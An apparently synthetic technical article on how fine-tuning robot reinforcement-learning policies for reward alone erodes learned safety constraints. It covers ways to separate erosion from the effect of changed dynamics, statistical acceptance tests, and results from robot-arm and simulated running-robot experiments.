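# How fine-tuning for reward erodes learned constraints in reinforcement learning policies

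## Constrained policies and why they are fine-tuned

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts, a numerical signal scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For machines that can injure people or break themselves, engineers often add a second signal that counts unwanted events, and they train the controller to keep that count low while it does its job. When the machine or its surroundings later change and performance drops, someone trains the controller further to restore performance. Further training that scores only performance can undo the controller's avoidance of unwanted events, and the performance figures may not show this. Erosion is the rise in unwanted events that the further training causes, as distinct from any rise caused by the changed surroundings alone (the shift effect).

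### The constrained decision problem

A policy is the rule by which a controller chooses. For each state, such as a robot arm's joint angles and its distance from a target, the policy gives a probability for every available action. It is usually a neural network, and its standard symbol is π. After each action the environment moves to a new state according to its dynamics, and the controller receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, state the ordinary goal, which is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

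J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation E averages over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's actions and the environment's response.

Cost takes the same form. A cost function gives a number to each unwanted event, and J_C(π) is the expected total of those numbers when policy π is in control. The cost limit d is the largest expected total that the designer will accept. The constrained problem is then:

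maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A policy trained on this problem is a constrained policy. The limit d can apply to a whole run or, after rescaling, to a single step or decision, so a value of d is hard to interpret without its unit.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing the safety condition and lists a limit on expected total cost among the most popular. It attributes this popularity to the cost having the same form as the objective, expected total reward. The same methods can estimate both, and an algorithm can combine them in a weighted sum, which is the basis of Lagrangian training.

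*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) includes two simulated tasks with costs. In one, a robot earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 at every time step in which it moves faster than 3.2096 metres per second, so the speed that earns reward also breaks the constraint. In the other, a robot arm has to push a button or close a drawer with a coffee mug in the way, and the cost is the angle at which the mug tips. An engineer could instead write such penalties into the reward, but *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes that as arduous and notes that practitioners often prefer a separate cost for this reason.

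To train a policy to avoid cost, the algorithm runs it, records reward and cost, and estimates which actions led to more cost than usual. It then adjusts the network's weights to make those actions less likely. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method of this kind for a robot arm. Each update only lowers cost when measured cost is clearly over the limit, and only raises reward when it is clearly under. Near the limit, the algorithm combines the two updates after removing any part of each that conflicts with the other.

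Training produces a set of weights, with no separate list of forbidden actions. A cost critic, a network that predicts future cost, guides the updates during training but takes no part in choosing actions afterwards. In the arm's reaching task, the policy network has two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs, the requested speeds of two joints. The same 128 weights in the last layer must both bring the arm to its target and keep each joint short of its rotation limit, so an update meant to improve reaching can also change how well the arm avoids those limits.

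### Soft and hard constraints

A limit on expected cost is a soft constraint. It holds on average, so a policy that satisfies it may still cause unwanted events in some runs. A hard constraint allows no violations. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) makes this distinction and considers only soft constraints, as does the 2026 study with the running robot and the mug. The 2026 study adds that under a hard constraint a controller must never lose safety-critical behaviour, which is a demanding requirement for any method that keeps training it.

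Wachi and colleagues' survey describes hard constraints of two strengths. Either the total cost of a run must stay under the limit with probability 1, or the cost of every step must. Researchers have used the per-step constraint for planetary exploration and medical treatment, where the harm from one bad action may be irreversible.

A limit on the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode falls between the soft and hard forms. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many robot specifications naturally take this form, such as a limit on the chance of hitting an obstacle. This differs from a limit on expected cost. If every unsafe step costs 1, with no discounting, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never less than the probability of at least one. A tight enough limit on expected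 cost therefore also caps the probability. But a limit on the probability does not guarantee a low expected cost, because a robot that seldom enters a forbidden area may stay there for a long time when it does.

Judging an adaptation requires knowing which kind of constraint the original policy satisfied. "Within its limit" may mean that violations were frequent but minor, rare but severe, or absent. The phrase also describes only the finished policy, under the dynamics in which it was measured. Mestres and colleagues point out that the usual constrained algorithms generally do not guarantee that the limit holds during training. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most methods for constrained decision problems use cumulative cost, so the soft form of constraint is the usual standard.

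### Why a finished policy needs more training

Most robot policies begin training in simulators, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies can practise at once. But simulators don't match reality exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) traces the mismatch to dynamics, perception, actuation and system design, and names physical contact as a key contributor. A policy can also learn behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors and fails on the real robot. One of the three robots that As and colleagues trained was a small race car, whose tyre friction and drifting are difficult to model.

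Hardware also changes after delivery. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) describes motors that heat up, current that saturates near contact and supply voltage that sags under load, so the same command produces a weaker, later or noisier movement. In the paper's simulated lifting task, a policy with three billion parameters succeeded every time with cool motors, 40% of the time under heat stress and 13% of the time under current stress. The paper also cites a two-armed robot whose success rate fell sharply within weeks. Its developers blamed wear in a few joints.

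Partly weakening a walking robot's joints has a similar effect. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) weakened between one and eight of the twelve joints of a simulated two-legged robot on flat ground. A policy trained on the healthy robot averaged a return of 14.89, while a policy that received an estimate of each joint's remaining strength averaged 52.14. The weakened robot could still do much more than it did under the old policy, which is why people are tempted to adapt the policy.

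Changes in load, terrain, temperature and lighting can also be reasons to fine-tune a policy, as can damage and repair. But not every change calls for new training. When Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas altered only properties such as mass or friction in their simulated robots, a single policy could learn to cope with all the variants. When they removed a leg, the robot had to crawl instead of walk, and no single way of moving suited both bodies.

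Adaptation fine-tuning means further training the existing constrained policy, called the prior policy, to recover performance in the new dynamics. Engineers can instead randomise the simulator's physics so that the first policy tolerates a wide range of conditions, but Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) observe in *SLowRL* that this tends to give overly cautious policies that leave much of the robot's ability unused. Engineers can also freeze the policy and correct its commands before they reach the motors. Sagar and Senanayake did this on a physical arm with heated motors and improved success by 10 to 15%. Fine-tuning remains attractive because it can bring large gains quickly. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) doubled the walking speed of a small humanoid with 20 minutes of training on the real machine.

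### Why the cost often drops out

Reward-only tuning is adaptation fine-tuning with no cost term in the objective. It can happen even when no one has decided that safety no longer matters. For example, Josifovski and colleagues formulate the simulator stage as a constrained problem, then define the goal on the real system as maximizing expected reward. The method they recommend does keep the cost, however.

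One reason is that a simulator can report every force and position exactly, while on a physical robot, as Hu and colleagues explain, external forces and the robot's speed over the ground are hard or impossible to measure directly. Their fine-tuning reward for walking depends only on the gap between actual and target speed, and they use the treadmill's speed in place of the robot's actual speed. A robot arm holds the humanoid by elastic ropes to protect it. The run ends if the torso tilts steeply or the horizontal force is large, which cuts off further reward and so indirectly discourages these failures. An unwanted event that doesn't end the run would not be discouraged in this way.

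Some cost functions are hard to write down. Chirra and colleagues note that travel time is an easy reward to specify for a self-driving car, but a cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and any other unsafe behavior, and account for every other vehicle and pedestrian in the scene. Even in a detailed simulator, evaluating such a function may take too much computation.

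Daneshmand and colleagues warn against relying on a cost critic trained in simulation to get around the sensing problem, because it suffers from the same mismatch with the real world as the policy it is supposed to check. A real cost sensor, where one exists, may still give noisy or late readings.

People probably also fine-tune for reward alone out of habit. They usually adapt a policy because the robot has become slow or clumsy, which is a problem with reward, and standard algorithms maximise reward unless someone adds a constraint. It is also easy to assume that the prior policy has already dealt with safety, but training a network on one objective can change other things it has learned.

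### Forgetting and KL divergence

Learned constraints often do not survive fine-tuning. Forgetting is the loss of earlier learned behaviour as a side effect of training on something else. Researchers have studied its severe form, catastrophic forgetting, in neural networks since the late 1980s. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) traces the work back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Plain fine-tuning of a simulator-trained policy on the real robot can alone cause catastrophic forgetting, according to As and colleagues.

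In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions affect which states it sees next. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that gets worse in situations it used to handle well because early fine-tuning never visits them. The decline may go unnoticed until the policy reaches those situations again.

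Studies of forgetting commonly measure it by reward or task success. These measures would not detect erosion in a robot that does its old job as fast as before but now exceeds its cost limit, so erosion has to be measured by cost.

One can also ask how far the policy has moved, whatever the consequences. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a fine-tuned policy π and a prior policy π₀ in the same state s, it is:

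KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a|s) × log[ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ]

The sum runs over the available actions a. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, weighted by how often the new policy picks that action. The result is zero if the two policies give every action the same probability in that state, and large if the new policy often does what the old one almost never did. Swapping the two policies generally gives a different number. To compare whole policies, one averages the result over states, and the average depends on which states are included.

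*RL's Razor* (2025) links forgetting to KL divergence from the starting model. Its experiments fine-tuned language models and simulated robot policies under dozens of settings, some with reinforcement learning and some by imitating given answers. When forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, the results from different methods fell on a single curve. This is a reason to monitor KL divergence, and perhaps to penalise it. However, the experiments measured forgetting as a drop in earlier abilities, not a loss of constraints. KL divergence also has no cost term, so a shift towards a dangerous action counts the same as an equal shift towards a harmless one.

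### The detour and the shortcut

In this invented example, a warehouse robot repeatedly reaches a point on its route where it can take a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut crosses a walkway that people use, and each crossing incurs a cost of 1. The detour goes around the walkway. The choice on one visit doesn't affect later visits, so the policy at this point is a single number, the probability p of taking the shortcut. The prior policy has p = 0.01, and the cost limit is 0.10 per decision.

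Then the robot's wheels wear smooth, and it sometimes slips on the detour and slides into the walkway. *Physical AI* (2026) lists unexpected slip as a typical symptom of a gap between the dynamics in training and in use. The shortcut now also earns 1 more reward than the detour.

| | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the prior policy | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Cost in the old dynamics | 0 | 1 |
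| Cost in the new dynamics | 1 with probability 0.05, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Reward in the new dynamics | some baseline amount | the same amount plus 1 |

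## Measuring how much of the constraint was lost

Suppose engineers fine-tune the warehouse robot for reward alone, and the tuned policy takes the shortcut on 20% of its decisions instead of 1%. Average reward rises by 0.19 per decision. Average cost per decision was 0.01 before the wheels wore smooth and is now 0.24, over the limit of 0.10. The worn wheels and the training both raised the cost, but these two figures are not enough to work out how much each contributed.

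### Four measurements

Running the prior and tuned policies in both the old and new dynamics, with learning switched off, separates the causes. If p is the probability that a policy takes the shortcut, its average cost is p in the old dynamics and p + 0.05(1 − p) in the new.

| Average cost per decision | Old dynamics | New dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Prior policy (p = 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.0595 |
| Tuned policy (p = 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.24 |

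Let J_old and J_new be expected cost in the old and new dynamics, with π₀ again the prior policy and π the tuned one. The total rise in cost is J_new(π) − J_old(π₀). Adding and subtracting J_new(π₀) splits it in two:

J_new(π) − J_old(π₀) = [ J_new(π₀) − J_old(π₀) ] + [ J_new(π) − J_new(π₀) ]

total rise = shift effect + erosion

0.23 = 0.0495 + 0.1805

This identity holds for any two policies and any change in dynamics. Here, fine-tuning caused 78% of the rise. The prior policy would have stayed within its limit on the worn wheels, so fine-tuning caused the violation.

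The tuned policy's cost in the old dynamics does not appear in the identity, but it matters if new wheels restore those dynamics. The loss is then J_old(π) − J_old(π₀) = 0.19. This is slightly larger than the erosion because switching from the detour to the shortcut adds 1 to the cost in the old dynamics but only 0.95 in the new, where the detour already costs 0.05. The loss can exceed the erosion by much more. For example, a robot with a damaged leg may be too slow to break a speed limit until someone repairs the leg, even if its tuned policy does little to avoid speeding.

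The shift effect can also be negative, in which case the total rise understates the erosion. If damage slows a robot and lowers its average cost from 0.08 to 0.01, and training then raises the cost back to 0.08, the total rise is zero but the erosion is 0.07.

A cost curve recorded during training cannot separate forgetting from the effect of switching tasks. Coursey and colleagues (2026) found that one algorithm's cost jumped when a robot arm moved from closing a faucet to pushing a button, and they concluded that the policy had forgotten the constraint. But a policy with no practice at pushing buttons could have knocked over the mug more often even before its first update on the new task. The cost jumped again on the second visit to the button task, after the policy had practised it, which is better evidence of forgetting. Running the frozen policy on the new task would have measured the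 effect of the switch directly.

### What to count

The constraint limits expected total cost, so that is the first thing to measure. It can be estimated by freezing the policy's weights, running many episodes and averaging their total costs. A benchmark's "total cost" may be a different quantity. Coursey and colleagues, for example, add up all the costs during training on a task and divide by the number of visits to that task. Their figure includes violations from early in training that the finished policy may no longer commit, so it reflects safety during training more than the safety of the finished policy.

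An average can also depend heavily on a few accidents. In the coffee-mug tasks, a mug lying flat adds 90 to the total cost at each time step, and the episode continues after the mug falls. A mug that falls at step 100 of 500 and stays down therefore adds 36,000, as much as a one-degree tilt throughout 72 episodes. For ordinary reward-maximising training on these tasks, the standard deviation of total cost was more than twice the mean.

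Another measure, used in *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), is the share of safety-critical states in which the policy's most probable action is safe. A state is safety-critical if at least one available action is unsafe, and an action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. Each safety-critical state counts equally, however often the policy reaches it.

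This score would not detect the erosion for the warehouse robot in the old dynamics. The detour is the most probable action under both policies, so both score 1, although the tuned policy sends the robot across the walkway one time in five. Anisimov and colleagues assume that the robot always takes its most probable action, and the score suits that case. If the robot instead samples its actions from the policy, a better measure is the total probability of the safe actions, which falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

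Under the new dynamics, the detour has a 5% chance of ending in the walkway, so both actions count as unsafe by the strict definition and both policies score 0. Labelling an action unsafe only when its risk exceeds a stated threshold, such as 10%, makes the score informative again.

The share of trajectories without a violation is closer to what an operator sees, but it depends on the length of a run. If each run includes ten decisions at the walkway, the prior policy completes 90% of its runs without a violation in the old dynamics and 54% in the new, while the tuned policy completes 6% without a violation in the new dynamics. With one decision per run, the figures for the new dynamics would be 94% for the prior policy and 76% for the tuned policy, so comparisons need runs of equal length. This measure also treats a run with one violation the same as a run with fifty.

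The share of critical states in which an agent acts safely can be higher or lower than the share of its trajectories that are free of unsafe actions. When Anisimov and colleagues returned fine-tuned agents to their original tasks, the agents in one grid world were safe in 93% of critical states and on every trajectory, while those in another were safe in 88% of critical states but on only 10% of trajectories. An unsafe choice affects a trajectory only if the agent reaches the state where it makes that choice, so a single one on the usual route makes almost every run unsafe. An agent whose unsafe choices are all in states it never visits will act unsafely once a blocked aisle, a push or a further change in dynamics brings it to one of those states.

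### Results that look safe

In 2025, Coursey and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next. On the undamaged running robot, an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to network weights that mattered for earlier behaviour, lost 26% of its reward between visits. An algorithm that constrains cost at every update lost 47%. The EWC policy therefore had the better forgetting score, even though it ignored the speed limit and its total cost was about 32 times as high (25,044 against 787).

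Low cost may mean that a robot has become bad at its job. A robot that can barely run doesn't break a speed limit, and an arm that never reaches the button seldom tips the mug in front of it. In Coursey and colleagues' 2026 mug tasks, the algorithm with the lowest total cost completed only 1% of its tasks. It also had the best forgetting score, because it had learned almost nothing to forget. Evaluations therefore need to report reward or task success alongside cost. It also helps to start some test episodes in states where a violation is easy, such as with the robot already running just below the speed limit.

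A runtime filter can hide erosion completely. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studies a filter that uses a model of the dynamics to check each action the policy proposes. If the action could lead to a violation, the filter substitutes the closest safe action. With a filter that blocked every shortcut, the warehouse robot's cost in the old dynamics would be zero before and after tuning, while the share of blocked decisions would rise from 1% to 20%. A policy trained with a filter may also come to depend on it and perform badly without it.

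The remedy is to test with the filter off in simulation, where a violation harms no one. On the physical robot the filter stays on, and a log of its corrections provides indirect evidence. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues treat the size of a correction as a measure of how unsafe the proposed action was. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that frequent intervention can be normal in some designs, so the tuned policy's corrections are best compared with the prior policy's, behind the same filter and in the same conditions.

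Human intervention creates a similar difficulty because when an operator stops the robot, nobody finds out whether a violation would have followed. Yang and colleagues recommend counting such episodes as unresolved and reporting a range. In their example, 500 episodes include no known violations and 12 interventions, so the share of violations in the sample could be anywhere from 0 to 2.4%. Treating all 12 as violations gives a 95% upper bound of 3.9% on the underlying rate, whereas discarding them lowers the bound to about 0.6%.

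### How many episodes are enough

A test with no violations does not show that the violation rate is zero. If each episode independently has probability r of containing a violation, the chance that n episodes are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, credits it to the statistician Hanley, and recommends the approximation for n above 30. For smaller samples, the exact formula is easy to use. *Physical AI* gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. After 300 clean episodes, the bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher,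 fewer than one in twenty such tests would come out clean.

The calculation assumes independent episodes. Cutting one long run into ten pieces does not produce ten independent trials, and even separate runs may share the same lighting, calibration, temperature and operator. Yang and colleagues give a correction for tests that take place in sessions:

effective number of episodes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

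Here m is the number of episodes per session and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same session. With 300 episodes in 15 sessions of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of episodes is about 103, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.9%. Adding episodes in new sessions therefore improves the evidence more than adding the same number to existing sessions. The bound applies only to the conditions tested, and it limits how often violations happen but not how severe they are.

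Measuring erosion means comparing two policies, and detecting a small difference between them takes a large sample. Yang and colleagues also give a formula for the required sample size. At the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it gives about 58 decisions per policy to detect the warehouse robot's rise from 0.0595 to 0.24. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 episodes per policy. Few physical robots can run that many, so small amounts of erosion can usually be measured only in simulation. If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, an evaluator can also give it a fixed set of states and read the probability of each unsafe action directly from the network. This method has no sampling error, but it covers only the states in the set.

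### An acceptance test

Much of the work has to happen before the first update, because some measurements may be impossible afterwards. The engineer should:

- save an exact copy of the prior policy, with the firmware, calibration and filter settings;
- measure its reward and cost in the old dynamics, on a healthy machine or in a simulator that matches one;
- run it in the new dynamics, with the same starting conditions and run lengths that the tuned policy will face;
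- record how often the filter corrects it and by how much;
- write down the cost limit, the largest acceptable erosion, the confidence level and the number of test episodes.

If running the prior policy on the changed machine is too dangerous, researchers can run it in a simulator adjusted to the new dynamics, but the estimate of erosion is then only as accurate as the simulator. Setting the thresholds in advance prevents anyone from relaxing them after a disappointing result.

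The engineer also needs a fixed set of safety-critical states (hazard states), including ones the robot seldom reaches in ordinary work. Past incidents are a good source, as are moments when the filter or an operator intervened. The engineer can also create hazard states by combining difficult conditions. Yang and colleagues describe a hospital robot that meets a wheelchair user in a crowded corridor, at night, on a wet floor. They note that 100,000 daytime runs through empty corridors do not cover this case. For the warehouse robot, the set might include the walkway decision with a person approaching, with a person hidden behind shelving, and with a heavy load on board. These states should stay out of the fine-tuning data, because a policy can learn the right action for them and still choose badly in similar ones.

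Each group of hazard states needs its own score. In another invented case from Yang and colleagues, a warehouse policy succeeds in 96% of episodes overall but in only 78% of those with low light and partly hidden shelves, which make up 5% of its work. Scoring groups separately takes many episodes. With 20 groups, a 1% bound on each requires 6,000 clean episodes in total.

The tuned policy passes if the upper confidence bound on its violation rate is below the limit in every group. If the constraint limits average cost, the same test applies to that cost. Yang and colleagues illustrate the rule with two picking robots and a 1% limit on unsafe actions. The first robot completes 94% of its tasks but fails because it takes 12 unsafe actions in 1,000 trials, which gives an upper bound of 1.91%. The second completes 91% and passes, with 2 unsafe actions and an upper bound of 0.60%.

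Engineers should roll back to the saved prior policy if erosion exceeds the agreed amount, if any hazard group fails, or if the filter corrects the tuned policy clearly more than it corrected the prior one. These checks continue after release. Yang and colleagues recommend starting in shadow mode, in which the new policy proposes actions without controlling the robot, then moving to a few robots, with a rollback at preset thresholds. Shadow mode provides weak evidence about erosion because the old policy still determines which states the robot encounters.

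Restoring the prior policy removes the erosion but leaves the shift effect. The warehouse robot would return to an average cost of 0.0595, within its limit of 0.10. If the wheels slipped on 15% of detours instead of 5%, the prior policy would have an average cost of 0.1585, so restoring it would not be enough. The robot would have to stop or work under restrictions until someone repaired it or trained a policy that met the limit on worn wheels. Whoever replaces the wheels should also restore the prior policy, because the tuned policy would still have a cost of 0.20 per decision on new wheels.

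## What robot and simulation experiments found

Few published experiments take a policy that has learned to keep its cost low and then fine-tune it for reward alone. Josifovski and colleagues did this with a physical robot arm, which makes their work the most direct test of erosion among the three main studies. The other two, from a group at Vanderbilt University, put simulated robots through long sequences of damage, repair and new tasks. Their policies either never trained on cost or trained on it throughout. The large differences in cost between these policies are therefore weaker evidence about reward-only tuning than they seem.

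### Reward-only tuning on a real arm

Josifovski and colleagues' policy controlled two of the seven joints of a KUKA LBR iiwa 14 robot arm. The arm started upright and had ten seconds, or 100 decisions, to reach one of four targets and balance there. The episode ended immediately if the first joint turned more than 150 degrees in either direction or the second more than 80.

The reward at each step was minus the distance from the arm's tip to the target. The penalty for hitting a joint limit was that distance multiplied by the time left in the episode, so early violations far from the target received the largest penalties.

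The team first trained the policy in a simulator for 200 updates of 64 episodes each, with a limit of 0.12 on the average cost per step. To make the policy robust, they varied the joints' stiffness and damping over a hundredfold range and added 20% noise to its observations. They then adapted it on the real arm and, separately, in a simulator matched to that arm. They adapted it to one target at a time, running ten updates of ten episodes each before changing the target. The whole sequence took 40 updates and 400 episodes, or at most 67 minutes of movement. The results are averages over five random seeds.

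The team compared five strategies. For those whose objective included cost, they lowered the cost limit to a tenth of its original value, 0.012, to discourage unsafe exploration.

| Adaptation objective | Cost term | EWC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy left as it was) | – | – | Hits joint limits at some targets |
| Reward | No | No | Slightly more reward, but overshoots and keeps hitting limits |
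| Reward and EWC | No | Yes | Slightly more reward, but overshoots and keeps hitting limits |
| Reward and cost | Yes | No | Low cost, but fits the current target at the expense of the others |
| Reward, cost and EWC | Yes | Yes | Low cost and similar results on all targets, but slower to adapt |

Under the two strategies that had no cost term, the arm learned to move faster, overshot its target, ran into its joint limits and did not recover. The unadapted policy also hit joint limits at some targets, but the team tested it under the same conditions as the adapted policies, so the extra violations after reward-only tuning count as erosion. The paper presents the costs for this task only in graphs, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

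EWC did not prevent the erosion, even though it pulled the network's weights back towards those of a policy that had learned the constraint. The team tested only one penalty strength, κ = 1. A stronger penalty might have preserved more of the constraint, but it would probably have slowed adaptation.

The design of the reward may have made the erosion worse. Suppose the arm is stuck 0.1 metres from its target with 50 steps left. Staying there would lower its total reward by 5. If a joint hits its limit instead, the episode ends and the arm avoids that loss, but it incurs a cost of 0.1 × 50 = 5, which cancels the benefit. Without the cost term, hitting a joint limit can give the arm more total reward than hovering near the target, which might also explain why the arm did not recover. Erosion could be slower or smaller in tasks where a violation brings no reward.

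The strategies that kept the cost term stayed within the original limit on average and moved towards the stricter one. They did so partly by approaching the target slowly, or by staying away from it when it was close to the second joint's limit, which reduced the reward they could gain. Part of their improvement over the unadapted policy also came from the stricter limit, since the original training had aimed only for 0.12.

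EWC helped when the cost term was in place. Without EWC, the policy adapted faster to each new target but became specialised, and on the real arm it started each new target with a much worse reward. Its weights changed a lot regardless of their importance in the original training, while EWC reduced the changes to important weights. Only the combination of reward, cost and EWC beat the unadapted policy on both reward and cost across all four targets. EWC therefore preserved the general ability to reach targets, but the policy needed a cost term to keep avoiding joint limits.

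The team also tried the combined method on a harder task, in which the arm had to move its gripper to a five-centimetre box on a stand without hitting the stand or its joint limits. After ten updates on a single box position, grasp success on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost per step fell from 0.1 to zero. In the matched simulator, success rose from 20% to 40%. These rates are all multiples of 20%, which would fit one test grasp for each of the five seeds, so the gain on the real arm may be only two extra grasps. The results suggest that a policy can adapt without losing its constraint. They provide no evidence about erosion, because the experiment compared the combined method only with the unadapted policy and not with a reward-only version.

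### Running robots with a speed limit

Coursey and colleagues (2025) trained two standard simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, to run as far as they could under a speed limit. After every million training steps, the cheetah lost or regained its front or back leg, and the ant lost or regained its two front or two back legs. Training ran for 8 million steps, with the intact body appearing four times, and the team repeated it with five seeds.

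They compared three algorithms. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) looks for the update that raises reward most while keeping predicted cost under the limit. It also caps the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. The second algorithm combines EWC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that maximises reward and has no cost term. The third, Safe EWC, is the same combination but replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is the cost and the multiplier λ is fixed at 5.

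| Total cost per visit | CPO | PPO+EWC | Safe EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, intact | 787 | 25,044 | 680 |
| Cheetah, no back leg | 386 | 1,074 | 396 |
| Cheetah, no front leg | 630 | 707 | 17 |
| Ant, intact | 874 | 11,543 | 323 |
| Ant, no back legs | 914 | 2,551 | 218 |
| Ant, no front legs | 872 | 6,847 | 305 |

PPO+EWC had by far the highest cost on both intact robots, but its policy had never been trained on cost and so had learned no constraint. EWC preserves whatever the network has learned, which in this case was to run as fast as possible. The result shows that EWC does not create a constraint, but not whether it would preserve an existing one.

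Losing the front leg slowed the cheetah so much that its cost under PPO+EWC fell from 25,044 to 707, slightly below CPO's cost on the intact body. An engineer who tested only the damaged robot could conclude that the policy respected the limit.

On the intact cheetah, Safe EWC earned more reward than CPO (2,693 against 2,034) at a slightly lower cost, and by the fourth visit to the intact body it was breaking the speed limit less than CPO. This is consistent with a policy that retains its constraint from one visit to the next. The evidence from the ant is weaker because the two EWC methods took four to five million steps to learn to run well, and until then they were too slow to incur much cost, which lowered their total costs.

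Coursey and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with more algorithms and added the coffee-mug tasks. PPO-Lag treats λ as a Lagrange multiplier and adjusts it during training. CPPO-PID adjusts λ with a controller that responds to how far cost exceeds the limit, how long it has done so and how fast it is rising. CF-EWC is a variant of EWC that takes cost into account when determining which weights to protect.

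| | Cheetah reward | Cheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Mug task success | Mug task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 831 | 2,676 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
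| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 2,689 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

These figures are averages over five seeds and all the bodies or tasks in a sequence. The 2026 study also tested plain PPO, and adding EWC to it had no consistent effect on cost. With EWC, cost was 13% lower on the cheetah, 20% higher on the ant and 16% higher in the mug tasks, but all three differences are smaller than the standard deviations. EWC also did not reduce the forgetting of reward on the cheetah, where both versions had a forgetting score of 0.242.

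CPO's forgetting score on the cheetah was 0.588, much worse than PPO's 0.242. CPPO-PID also trains under a constraint and scored the same as PPO, so CPO's result doesn't show that constrained training in general causes forgetting. The team tuned each method separately, and CPO had a larger network than PPO on the cheetah (128 units against 32) and a higher learning rate. PPO-Lag is a fairer comparison because its network size and learning rate matched PPO's. Its cost was still 89% lower than PPO's, so the constraint probably accounts for most of the reduction.

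The team also tested experience replay, which mixes old experience into each update. It had the lowest forgetting score in the cheetah environment, but it earned only a quarter of PPO's reward, so the policy had little to forget and seldom ran fast enough to break the speed limit. Experience replay ran out of memory in the other two environments.

### Two changes to EWC that did not lower cost

Safe EWC applies its penalty through the reward. PPO makes an action more likely when the rewards that follow it are higher than predicted, so subtracting 5 from the reward for every speeding step makes speeding less likely. On the cheetah, Coursey and colleagues tried instead adding five times the cost to the training loss, the quantity that the algorithm minimises. Average total cost rose from 393 to 6,423.

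The second figure is identical to the cost of PPO+EWC with no penalty. The reward, the forgetting score and the standard deviations also match to the last printed digit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the cost term was weak compared with the other terms in the loss. But even a weak penalty would normally change the results at least slightly, so this one more likely had no effect on training.

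The cost recorded in past episodes does not depend on the network's current weights, so adding it to the loss changes the loss but not its gradient, which the algorithm uses to adjust the weights. Anyone who writes a cost penalty can check for this mistake by training with a very large penalty coefficient λ. If the policy's behaviour stays the same, the penalty is not contributing to the gradient.

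EWC measures a weight's importance by averaging over steps sampled from an earlier task. CF-EWC first divides each step's contribution by 1 + c, where c is the cost at that step. A step above the speed limit therefore counts half as much as one below it, and a step with the mug lying flat counts 1/91 as much as one with the mug upright. This is meant to leave the weights behind unsafe behaviour free to change while protecting the rest.

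Cost was close to that of PPO+EWC: 2% lower on the cheetah, 3% lower in the mug tasks and 1% higher on the ant. This is probably because the objective still rewarded only performance, so although the weights behind speeding were freer to change, nothing pushed them towards slower running. Also, if a robot is speeding in nearly every sampled step, the rule halves the importance of every weight, which is the same as halving κ.

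Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods should explicitly retain safe behaviour, not just forget unsafe behaviour. They did not test whether CF-EWC could do this for a policy that began with a constraint. Such a policy would have more low-cost steps to protect, but it might have so few costly ones that CF-EWC would differ little from ordinary EWC.

### Cost jumps in the mug tasks

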